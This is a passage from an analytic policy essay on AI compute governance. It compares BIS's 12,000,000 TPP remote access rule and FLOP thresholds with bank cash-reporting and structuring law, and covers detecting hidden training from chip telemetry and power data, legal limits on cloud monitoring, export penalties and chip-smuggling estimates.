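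Industry lawyers have concentrated on past deployments. Morrison Foerster describe some of BIS's statements about data centres that already had Chinese remote users as "significant but contestable". Operators had relied on BIS's published opinions for years, so any suggestion that their old contracts were unlawful would alarm them. It would also complicate the 90-day deadline, because licence applicants must describe the business they have been doing. If BIS wants full applications, it would do well to promise not to use them to punish rentals that its own opinions had allowed.

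Morrison Foerster also suggests that the industry consider commenting on the limit of 12,000,000 TPP and the method of adding up linked sites. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator might do that to keep clear records or to hold each site's total below the limit.

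## Thresholds and splitting activity to stay below them

An operator that separates its sites to keep each one below 12,000,000 TPP has much the same incentive as a bank customer who deposits $9,900 because the bank must report anything above $10,000. The customer is committing a crime, but the operator may be acting lawfully, because the remote access rule doesn't combine the TPP of sites that really are separate.

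Thresholds exempt the many people whose activity is too small to matter, so that officials can concentrate on the few whose activity might. But people can also learn from a threshold how much they can do before they face scrutiny.

### What a threshold measures

A threshold can apply to the size of one transaction, to a total over time, or to the capacity that someone has available. The threshold for cash reports applies to one transaction, although banks must add up the cash that one person pays in or takes out on the same day. Limits in FLOP apply to the total number of operations in a training run. The TPP limit applies to capacity, so it depends on how fast the chips are, not how long the customer uses them.

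A bank clerk can check a transaction against a limit immediately, but customers can easily avoid the limit by splitting the transaction. A limit on the total prevents this if somebody keeps a running count, but the customer then crosses the limit only partway through the work. Egan and Heim suggested that cloud providers set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of a FLOP limit, and cut off any customer that reached the limit without passing the identity checks. If the limit is on the computing capacity a customer rents, the provider knows on the first day whether the customer is above it, but an afternoon's rental counts the same as a year's.

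Rules can combine these measures. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, companies in many countries could have imported up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, buyers would have had to tell BIS when they reached the yearly maximum, and BIS would have had to receive advance notice of any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, or about 200 H100s. BIS would therefore have heard about large buyers well before they reached the maximum.

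### The $10,000 cash report

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 and left the Treasury to decide which transactions banks should report. In 1972 the Treasury chose cash transactions above $10,000, and it has never adjusted the figure for inflation. GAO calculates that the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880. The threshold has therefore lost 86 percent of its value, and banks must now report much smaller transactions in real terms. The American Bankers Association (2024) traces the figure back to the 1940s and puts its modern equivalent at nearly $170,000, but the association wants fewer reports, and the earlier starting date helps its case.

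The number of cash reports grew by about 62 percent between fiscal years 2002 and 2023, and GAO thinks inflation may be part of the reason. FinCEN received 20.5 million reports in fiscal year 2024, or about 56,000 a day (FinCEN, 2025). GAO estimates that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014.

Investigators would probably not have missed most cash reports if they had never been filed. In 2023 law enforcement agencies looked at less than 3 percent of the cash reports filed over the previous ten years. Criminal investigators at the IRS (2026) search suspicious activity reports more than 2.2 million times a year and cash reports about 866,000 times, although there are over four times as many cash reports. Baer and Rozansky, who work for the Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby, call for abolishing cash reports in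 *It's time to do away with the obsolete currency transaction report*. They overlook that a report can deter criminals from depositing cash even if nobody reads it.

GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) found that the volume of cash reports made them difficult and expensive to analyse, and that the government could cut that volume substantially without harming law enforcement. Thirty years later, GAO was still recommending that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports.

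### When structuring became a crime

Structuring means splitting an activity into pieces so that each stays below a reporting threshold. Bank customers had little need to do this until 1985, because regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules until that year, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. According to Egan and Heim, banks then reported far more transactions and customers became more evasive. The duty to report fell on the bank, and courts disagreed about whether a customer who split a deposit had broken any law.

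Congress made structuring a crime on 27 October 1986, for transactions completed more than three months after that date, according to the legislative history in the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Egan and Heim mistakenly credit the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which only widened the offence, for example to cover structuring to avoid the reports that car dealers and other ordinary businesses must file when they receive large cash payments.

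The offence of structuring depends on purpose. A restaurant owner who deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what the restaurant took has done nothing wrong. If she takes $11,000 and holds back $2,000 to avoid the report, she has committed a crime, even if she earned every dollar honestly. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if she did it while breaking another federal law or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

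In January 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who had split up a payment on a casino debt. It held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting payments in this way, called structuring, was illegal. Congress removed that requirement that September. The broader offence caught people whose money came from lawful sources, and in 2019 Congress restricted the IRS's power to seize such money for structuring.

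Banks also help prevent structuring. Since 1987 they have had to treat multiple cash transactions as one if they know that the transactions are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a day. GAO found that some banks were unsure how to apply this rule, and some investigators complained of large combined reports about unrelated people. Banks must also file a suspicious activity report on transactions that look designed to avoid the cash report. Someone who splits an $11,000 deposit to avoid a routine report that probably nobody would read may therefore trigger the type of report that investigators use most.

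### Converting 12,000,000 TPP into training runs

Three of the legal limits on compute are worth comparing. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and places extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The revoked US executive order of 2023 put its reporting limit at 10²⁶ FLOP. The remote access rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP is harder to compare because it refers to the speed of the chips. This is how much training it allows:

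1. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800.
2. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips. (The round figure of 16,000 used earlier gives 750.)
3. At top speed, 760 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
4. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If they achieve 40 percent of their top speed, a reasonable assumption for a large run, they perform 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
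5. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

That is less than a quarter of the EU limit, about a fortieth of the limit in the revoked order, and roughly a ninth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. At Amazon's mid-2026 rate of $5.19 per chip-hour, it would cost about $8.5 million.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 are enough. The table shows how many of each chip a developer would need to reach each limit. The counts for limits in FLOP are based on 90 days of training at 40 percent of top speed.

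| Limit | What it measures | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access rule: 12,000,000 TPP | Speed of the chips available | 760 | 333 |
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ FLOP | Total operations in training | 3,250 | 1,430 |
| Revoked US order: 10²⁶ FLOP | Total operations in training | 32,500 | 14,300 |

The 333 B200s would do the same amount of 16-bit training as the 760 H100s, because TPP accounts for speed. Its correction for bit length is not always as reliable. Export law uses a chip's highest TPP at any bit length, and Nvidia improved the newer B300 mainly for 4-bit numbers, which are more useful for running models than for training them. The B300's TPP is about 60,000, so 200 B300s reach the limit, but they would do only about three fifths as much 16-bit training as the 333 B200s.

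A capacity limit also doesn't restrict how long a company can use the chips. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s for 13 months could exceed the EU limit without the data centre needing a licence, and in three years it could pass GPT-4's total training compute. Few developers would want to wait that long, since better chips and methods would overtake them before they finished. Still, the limit BIS chose slows such a company down but doesn't cap what it can eventually train.

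### Why a fixed limit drifts

Inflation gradually lowered the real value of the cash threshold without anyone deciding to lower it. Cheaper computing similarly reduces the cost of reaching a limit set in FLOP. At the rental rate above, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $36 million. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost $9 million in five years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that a limit at the level of GPT-4 would capture only a handful of models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP.

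Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because developers need less computing to reach the same capability. Cash reporting thresholds have no real equivalent of this problem. If the computing needed halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and its developer could then stay under the EU limit.

Cheaper computing is a reason to raise the threshold, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Egan and Heim wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly, and thought it might also rise if society became better at coping with powerful models. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold. But the history of cash reporting, and of the supercomputer export limits that the United States kept raising too late, suggests that officials tend to leave a threshold alone until enough people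 complain.

Congress could tie the cash threshold to consumer prices. No such index exists for AI, but a legislator could set the limit at, say, a tenth of the largest known training run. That would work well for tracking the leading developers, because the number of companies above the limit would stay fairly small. It would be a poor way to catch models that could help someone build a biological weapon, because such a model does not become safer when someone else trains a larger one. For that purpose, the limit should fall as algorithms improve, even though more companies would then be above it.

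The TPP limit also becomes easier to reach as chips improve. Reaching it already takes fewer than half as many B200s as H100s, and each new generation will reduce the number further. An amount of computing that BIS calls "significant" in 2026 may be ordinary for a medium-sized company by 2030.

### Splitting among accounts, sites and providers

AI developers would normally avoid splitting a training run to stay below a threshold, because ten small groups of chips in different places are usually much less useful for training than one large group. The chips need fast connections to exchange partial results. A bank customer, by comparison, loses no money by splitting $99,000 into ten deposits of $9,900. Developers may become more willing to split training runs if researchers find ways to train with less communication, so a government should not rely on this reluctance for long.

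Egan and Heim made the provider responsible for noticing when one customer uses several accounts. They thought most providers probably do this already, to stop customers from getting around their terms of service. The provider would have to add up rentals by ultimate owner, so its count would be only as accurate as its ownership checks. If two companies like Newco hid their common parent, the provider would treat them as two small customers.

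The remote access rule partly avoids this difficulty because it counts all the computing power that a data centre supplies to companies from the countries concerned. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at one site, the total is over the limit. The operator doesn't have to work out whether they are really one company, but it still has to recognise that all three are Chinese. This method is harsh on the third customer, which may need a licence for a modest rental only because of what the other two rent.

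The rule also counts linked data centres together. This is a sensible test for training, because chips in unconnected data centres can't easily train a single model. It is a weaker test for running a finished model, because a company can put a copy in each data centre and the copies don't need to communicate.

The same rule includes one control with no quantity threshold. Stan reports that any shipment of advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, now requires a licence because the countries carry "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if monthly reports cover the shipments. Splitting an order achieves nothing when even the smallest order needs a licence. The drawback is that a Malaysian hospital buying a few chips now needs one too, although thresholds are meant to spare such customers.

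Splitting purchases among providers is the hardest form of splitting to detect, because a provider cannot see its competitors' billing records. Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information about customers who might be doing this. Such sharing is risky under American antitrust law, because competitors could use the information to fix prices or divide up the market. Egan and Heim were somewhat reassured by a statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But cyber-threat information is mostly technical, such as the addresses of hostile servers, whereas the size of a customer's order is useful to a rival's sales staff. Egan and Heim were right to ask for official guidance or a protective statute before providers start sharing.

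One proposed technique, private set intersection, lets two companies compare encrypted lists and learn only which entries appear on both. Two providers could use it to identify shared customers without revealing the rest. This reduces the antitrust problem, but because the technique finds only matching entries, it would miss a customer that uses a different company name with each provider unless the lists also included the customer's verified owners.

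Providers could instead report rentals to the government, which would add them up. Competitors would then learn nothing about each other, and banks already send their cash reports to one central database. But the government can only add up rentals that are reported to it. To find customers who exceed 12,000,000 TPP across several providers, it needs reports on rentals well below that, perhaps from 1,200,000 TPP, or about 76 H100s. That would cover many lawful companies, so reports on these smaller rentals should contain little more than the customer's name, owners and number of chips.

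Egan and Heim expected the problem to be small because most customers would be either far below the limit or clearly above it. That is plausible for a limit near the largest training runs, which cost tens of millions of dollars, because a customer just under it would stand out. It is much less plausible at 12,000,000 TPP, since many ordinary start-ups might want several hundred chips.

A government could also copy the structuring law and make it an offence to split rentals to avoid a report. Only the customer is certain to know about all the rentals, so it makes sense to put a duty on the customer. But large AI developers rent from several providers for ordinary reasons, such as price and a shortage of chips, so prosecutors would have to prove that a customer split its rentals to avoid a report. The law would also do little against a customer abroad who never enters the United States. It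 would be most useful against American resellers and brokers who help customers split rentals.

### Compute for running models

Limits on training compute are based on the assumption that training largely determines what a model can do. That is less true than it was in 2023, because developers now get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times during inference, when the finished model is run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the main threshold rules and found that neither the EU limit nor the revoked American one covers inference.

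Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can use much more computing for each answer. The smaller training run would be a tenth of the EU limit. The 760 H100s from the calculation above could finish it in about 39 days.

The amount of inference also determines how much work a model can do. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token, or word fragment, it produces. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and the chips achieve 10 percent of their top speed, since inference often uses chips less efficiently than training. The same 760 H100s would produce about 375,000 tokens a second, enough to run 7,500 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. If those copies are searching for weaknesses in other people's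 software, their number matters as much as how the developer trained the model.

The TPP limit covers inference because it applies to the capacity of the chips, whether they are training a model or running one. A FLOP limit could in principle cover inference too, but unlike a training run, which ends, a model adds to its total for as long as people use it. Officials would need to count FLOP over a set period, such as a month, and the limit would then work much like a limit on capacity.

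Checking customers would also be harder for inference than for training. Ansari notes that a large training run usually involves an identifiable customer with a long contract, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other software. The cloud provider often knows only the company that offers the model, not the people who use it, so that company would have to do much of the checking.

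Ansari concludes that training limits are still useful for first identifying models that might be dangerous, but can't govern what happens after training. Egan and Heim had deliberately left inference out of their scheme. If a government wanted to add it, the amount of capacity a customer uses would be a poor guide to danger, because a translation service with millions of users would cross a capacity limit long before a small group using a capable model to plan an attack.

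## What a cloud provider can see, and what it may be made to disclose

A cloud provider can't distinguish a translation service from a group planning an attack just by knowing how many chips each uses. Some of the other information it would need is already in its billing records, and it could get more by measuring its own equipment. The rest is in the customer's code and data, which providers generally promise not to look at and which American law protects more strongly than billing records.

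### From the invoice to the code

A bank sees how much a customer pays, to whom and when, but it usually learns the purpose only if somebody tells it. A cloud provider also sees how much a customer buys and when, but computing has no recipient whose name could suggest the purpose. Unlike a bank, the provider can take physical measurements. The table draws on an analysis by Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six providers in late 2023 and early 2024.

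| What the provider sees | What it can infer | Can the customer mislead it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses, device and language settings | Who the customer claims to be and roughly where it is | Yes, much of this is easy to fake |
| Type of chip and hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly, within one provider |
| Network layout and traffic | Which chips work together, and whether machines elsewhere take part | Partly, at a cost in speed |
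| Power draw and how busy the chips are | Whether the customer is probably training a model | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and the model itself | What the model is and what it is for | The provider normally can't look |

Suppose Newco rents 500 H100s for 60 days and tells its reseller that it renders films. The bill shows 720,000 chip-hours, which would fit either films or training. Network traffic is more informative, because chips rendering separate frames exchange little data with each other, while chips in a training run exchange data constantly and have little contact with the internet. Providers also meter outgoing data. A transfer of 200 gigabytes to an address in Shenzhen on the last day would be about the size of a model with 100 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, but a finished film could be just as large.

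Without seeing the code or data, the provider can't tell whether Newco trained its model on the genetic sequences of viruses, for example. Heim and colleagues consider direct access to customers' code and data an unacceptable way to check. Once a model is in use, the content also includes what people type into it, and Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs.

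### Telling training from other work

When a model learns from an example, the chips first compute its prediction and then work backwards to calculate how to adjust each weight. The backward step takes about twice as much computing as the prediction. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, and a customer who trains a model can't avoid the extra energy use.

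Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether AI training can be detected from readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. They took nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. Training was disguised in 421 of the runs, and the others included ordinary training, inference, cryptocurrency mining and scientific computing. Their software classified 30-second samples with 98.2 percent accuracy and mistook 3.06 percent of the other work for training. It needed no access to code or data and didn't slow the chips.

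They then acted as both evader and detector over five rounds, inventing new disguises and retraining the software to recognise them. In the last round the evader could study the software. One trick was to train for four seconds across the boundary between two five-second samples, so that training never filled more than half of either. Tactics like this succeeded up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on some of them, the software detected between 43 and 87 percent of the others. When several chips shared the disguised work, it detected at least 99.6 percent. That is encouraging because serious training needs many chips, but the experiments used at most eight at once and Newco has 500.

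A false-alarm rate of 3 percent is still high when few customers have anything to hide. Monitoring for longer would remove the random mistakes, but some customers' ordinary work may always look like training. Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare what they are running, comparing the declaration with the software's classification, and having a person follow up when the classification is uncertain. That seems right, since a mismatch is only grounds for asking the customer more questions.

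Rahman and Tajdari assume that the customer can't tamper with the readings. But an IaaS customer can install its own operating system, so a provider that rents out whole machines may have to get its readings some other way.

Another way is to measure electricity use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter for the whole building, read at least twice a second, could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most successful, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute samples, but a day of monitoring still detected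 87 percent of the runs disguised this way. In a small test, a model trained with this disguise needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same quality, which would nearly double Newco's bill.

All the power data in that study came from a simulation in which one job used nine tenths of the AI power. A data centre with hundreds of customers would show a different power pattern, and other repetitive work can produce a pattern similar to that of training. The method is better suited to a building with a single tenant. For example, Anthropic's landlords Macquarie and GIC could use a power meter to learn whether Anthropic was training a model, though not which model.

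Numerical precision is an unreliable sign of whether a workload is training or inference. People sometimes assume that training needs more precise numbers, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers.

The remote access rule exempts recommender systems, so a provider may also need to tell one type of model from another. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which software told ten AI model designs apart with 95 percent accuracy, so a provider might be able to check a customer's claim that it runs only recommender systems. But the experimenters ran most of the test workloads themselves, and real customers' workloads would be more varied.

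### Hiding the work and proving facts about it

Customers routinely encrypt stored data, but a chip normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and at that point the provider could in principle read it. Confidential computing protects data during the work as well. In outline:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area that the provider's staff and software can't read.
2. It computes a digital fingerprint of the software running there and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
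3. The customer checks the signature and fingerprint, and only then sends the key that unlocks its data.
4. The processor does the work inside the protected area and encrypts whatever leaves.

Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer it. The provider still knows who the customer is, how many chips it rents and how much power they draw, so a scheme based on chip-hours would still work. But the provider could not inspect the contents of a suspicious job.

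A regulator could also use the signed fingerprint to confirm a model's safety test score without seeing the model. The regulator would approve a program that runs the test and outputs only the score, and the customer would run it in the protected area and hand over the signed result. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers might similarly prove which data they had or hadn't used. They caution that nobody has fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and that one proposed check on training data requires showing the checker sensitive information.

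A signed result also covers only the work it describes. A customer could train an innocuous model in the protected area and a dangerous one on its other chips. The provider's billing records would help reveal this. If Newco's signed results accounted for 400,000 of its 720,000 chip-hours, someone should ask Newco how it used the other 320,000.

### The bank-records cases

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, which usually means the police need a warrant. Soon after Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, banks and their customers challenged it under this amendment. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Act's record-keeping rules. It reasoned that making a bank keep records is not a search, because the government still needs legal process to see them. The Court also upheld the reporting rules it considered, but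 held that the customers in the case could not challenge domestic cash reports, since none had shown that a bank would have to report their transactions. Justice Powell, who voted with the majority, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a customer has no protected privacy in his bank's copies of his cheques and deposit slips, because he gave the information to the bank voluntarily and took the risk that it would pass it on to the government. The Court applied the same reasoning, which lawyers call the third-party doctrine, to dialled telephone numbers in 1979.

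In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend the doctrine to a week of location records from a phone company. Such records reveal far more about a person's life than cheques do, and people can hardly avoid creating them. The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police looking for a bank robber had obtained a warrant ordering Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the bank. The government argued that it hadn't needed the warrant because it had looked at no more than two hours of each person's movements. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining the data was a search however short the period. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

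The majority in *Chatrie* didn't overrule *Miller*, and it again treated bank records as different in kind from location data. But it also compared the location data to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers.

A cloud provider's billing records look much more like the cheques than the location data. Both the customer and the provider need the records to settle the bill, and the information in them, how much computing a company did, is not very intimate. The customer's constitutional rights probably would not require the government to get a warrant for them.

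The provider has some legal protection of its own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that police could not punish a hotel for refusing to show them its guest register unless the hotel first had a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The Court did not question the duty to keep the register. A cloud rule that let officials demand customer files on the spot could fail for the same reason. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer computing or storage to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. Any duty to send routine reports would have to be reconciled with that statute, preferably by Congress.

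### Lu's argument about encrypted data

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, accepts that the government may require providers to report customers' identities and usage figures. She argues that access to encrypted content is another matter. Her case has five main premises:

1. A provider that searches customers' content because the law tells it to is acting for the government, so the Fourth Amendment applies.
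2. Customers who encrypt their content can reasonably expect it to stay private.
3. They keep that protection when they store the content with a provider, though usage figures probably have none.
4. They don't give it up by accepting the provider's terms of service.
5. Forcing a provider to write software that defeats its own encryption is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

**Acting for the government.** Most of the cases on whether a company's search counts as a government search concern images of child abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images if they find them but not to look for them, so several appeals courts have treated the platforms' searches as private. Lu thinks Commerce's 2024 proposal would have been constitutionally safe for the same reason, because it covered only training runs that the provider knew about. She is right that a law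 ordering providers to inspect training data would be different. But a duty to report only what a provider already knows, which is the safest under the Constitution, also gives the provider the least reason to look. Courts also disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has seen. Investigators would face the same dispute if a classifier flagged Newco's job and they wanted to see the data behind it.

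The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a right to privacy, partly because it resembles writing in a code or a foreign language, and the Fourth Amendment has never stopped anyone from translating. Lu answers that a translator can learn a language but can't guess a modern encryption key, so encryption keeps people out as a lock does. The later decision in *Chatrie* strengthens her position, since the Court's remark about documents on Google's servers didn't depend on their being encrypted. But according to Fallon, a lawyer who has written about *Chatrie*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google searches. A company that pays for confidential computing has a better claim to privacy than someone making such a search.

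A monthly bill is clearly a usage figure and a set of training data is clearly content, but second-by-second readings from the chips are harder to classify. Rahman and Tajdari mention research from 2022 in which the magnetic field around a chip's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network running on it. Heim and colleagues concede that some technical records could expose details of a customer's data. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they measured the heat coming from a house, even though the heat revealed nothing intimate. A provider checking the temperature of its own chips is in a much stronger legal position than police outside a home. But the more the government can reconstruct from such readings, the harder it will be to defend treating them as mere usage figures.

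Courts are divided on whether customers give up their privacy by accepting a provider's terms of service. One federal court found that a user had consented to Microsoft's searches of his cloud storage by accepting its terms, while an appeals court held that email users kept their privacy even though the provider's terms allowed it to read their messages. Lu notes that the big three providers' terms leave customers in control of their data and don't mention monitoring for the police, but providers can rewrite their terms. She also points out that people scroll past terms without reading them. That is less persuasive for an AI developer, whose lawyers will read a contract worth millions of dollars. If a law made consent to inspection a condition of every large rental, the dispute would be about whether the customer had any real choice.

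If these four premises hold, investigators can read the content only with a warrant or under an exception to the warrant rule. But a warrant addressed to the provider achieves little if only the customer has the key, so a government might want providers to build a way to access the content.

**Compelled speech.** Lu argues that ordering a cloud provider to write a back door would compel it to speak. She relies on rulings that encryption code can express ideas, and on the providers' public promises of privacy, which a back door would contradict. This is the most doubtful of her premises. Those rulings concerned academics who wanted to publish their code, and software that nobody reads and that only unlocks a server seems much less like speech. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would unlock a gunman's iPhone, but it got into the phone by other means before the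 courts settled whether the order was lawful. Since 1994 federal law has also required telephone companies to design their networks so that the police can tap them, although it mostly excuses them from breaking encryption to which they don't hold the key. Lu's practical objection is stronger. A back door would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous projects, and it would give thieves a new way to steal model weights.

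Lu adds that the government has more freedom to demand facts than opinions. It can more easily require a provider to record how many chips a customer used than to judge whether the customer's model could help hackers. If requiring a judgement were enough to make a duty unlawful, suspicious activity reports would be open to challenge too. But the distinction suits providers, which are good at counting chips. A duty to report customers' names, owners and chip-hours would probably survive however the courts resolve the rest. Lu acknowledges that such figures reveal less about the risk than the content would.

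### Foreign customers and European law

The customers that the US government most wants to monitor have the weakest claim to constitutional privacy. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents, because he had no substantial voluntary connection with the United States. A Shanghai company that rents chips in Malaysia is in much the same position. One that rents them in Virginia has a better argument, since it has a contract with an American company and its data is in the United States, but the law is unsettled. The provider's own rights don't depend on its customer's nationality. A back door built to monitor Chinese customers would also make the same product less secure for American ones.

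In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, whoever holds it. It would cover the passport of Newco's director, the names of its shareholders and the internet addresses of its engineers, but mostly not its chip-hours. A company needs a legal ground to use such personal data. A duty under EU or member-state law qualifies, but a duty under American law alone does not, so a provider in Frankfurt that checked owners to satisfy BIS would have to show that its legitimate interests outweighed those people's privacy. A foreign authority's order to hand over the data is enforceable only if a treaty supports it, although the provider may have another lawful ground for the transfer.

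The GDPR is stricter about content. When a customer's training data includes personal information, the provider can normally handle it only on the customer's instructions, unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise. An American inspection rule would not be enough.

The European Court of Justice has also been less willing than the US Supreme Court to treat record-keeping as harmless. In 2014 it struck down an EU law that made telephone and internet companies store data about everyone's communications for at least six months, even though the law excluded the content of those communications. In 2022 it ended the general public's right to look up companies' beneficial owners in national registers. European banks still have to identify their customers and keep the records for years, so a similar duty on cloud providers is possible. It would be much easier to defend if it covered only rentals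 of several hundred or more advanced chips, because the records would then include few private individuals.

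## Penalties, compliance and the refusal of lawful customers

Even a duty that survives every court challenge achieves little if nobody enforces it. American banks largely ignored the Bank Secrecy Act for its first 15 years.

### From a small fine to a cap on growth

The Bank of Boston pleaded guilty in February 1985 to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash that it had exchanged with foreign banks, mostly Swiss. It had also exempted two property companies linked to a local crime family from cash reporting.

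After the $500,000 fine, dozens of other banks searched their records and confessed to similar failures. The size of the fine can't explain this, because it came to only about 0.04 percent of the unreported money. Crocker National Bank paid $2.25 million that August, and Bank of America paid $4.75 million the following January. Cash reports rose from under a million a year in 1984 to several million a year by the end of the decade. Congress also made money laundering itself a crime in 1986, which gave banks another reason to report. But the first wave of confessions came before that law, when the main change was that bankers expected to be caught.

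In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion. Its monitoring software did not cover most types of domestic payment, so between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank failed to monitor about 92 percent of its transactions by volume, worth $18.3 trillion. Managers had kept the compliance budget flat while the bank grew. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One of them gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000, and five employees helped another network.

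Regulators also barred TD's American retail banks from growing beyond $434 billion in assets. A large bank can treat even a billion-dollar fine as a one-off cost, but a cap on growth costs it money every year until it satisfies its supervisors. The remote access rule could limit growth in a similar way, since a data centre that doesn't get its licence in time may be unable to buy more chips.

### What exporters have paid

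Seagate sold 7.4 million hard disk drives to Huawei without a licence in 2020 and 2021, after its only two competitors had stopped selling to Huawei. In April 2023, BIS imposed a $300 million penalty, its largest ever without a parallel criminal case. The penalty was more than twice BIS's estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales, but about a quarter of their $1.1 billion value, and Seagate could pay it over five years.

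Cadence, which makes chip design tools, supplied a Chinese customer associated with the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. It did so at least 59 times before ending the relationship in September 2020, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). In July 2025, almost five years later, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140.6 million in total.

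The *Annual Report to Congress* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents 2025 as a great improvement, with civil and criminal penalties rising from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million. But without Cadence's $95 million penalty, the civil total would have risen from $10 million to only $13 million, instead of $108 million. Seagate's penalty alone made 2023 a bigger year for civil penalties than 2025. The increase looks more durable in 2026, when BIS fined Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, the legal maximum of $252 million.

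BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Its enforcement chief, David Peters, thinks this is too little to deter violations, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. The fine would be modest for a cloud provider. If a provider knowingly rented Newco its 500 chips for $3.7 million in violation of the rules, BIS could fine it up to $7.4 million.

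### How many chips smugglers have moved

Seagate and Cadence are established companies with assets and reputations to lose, but many chip smugglers have neither. There is no official count of smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a widely cited estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips reaching China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

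The researchers simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud providers as fronts, order large volumes from server makers and forward some of the chips. The model repeatedly drew uncertain quantities, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, at random from plausible ranges, which the researchers took from known cases where they could. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, though sellers can exaggerate their stock.

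Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a larger total because it also covers 2025 and measures computing power. It estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. Epoch AI combined two calculations, one of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one of chips on sale in China.

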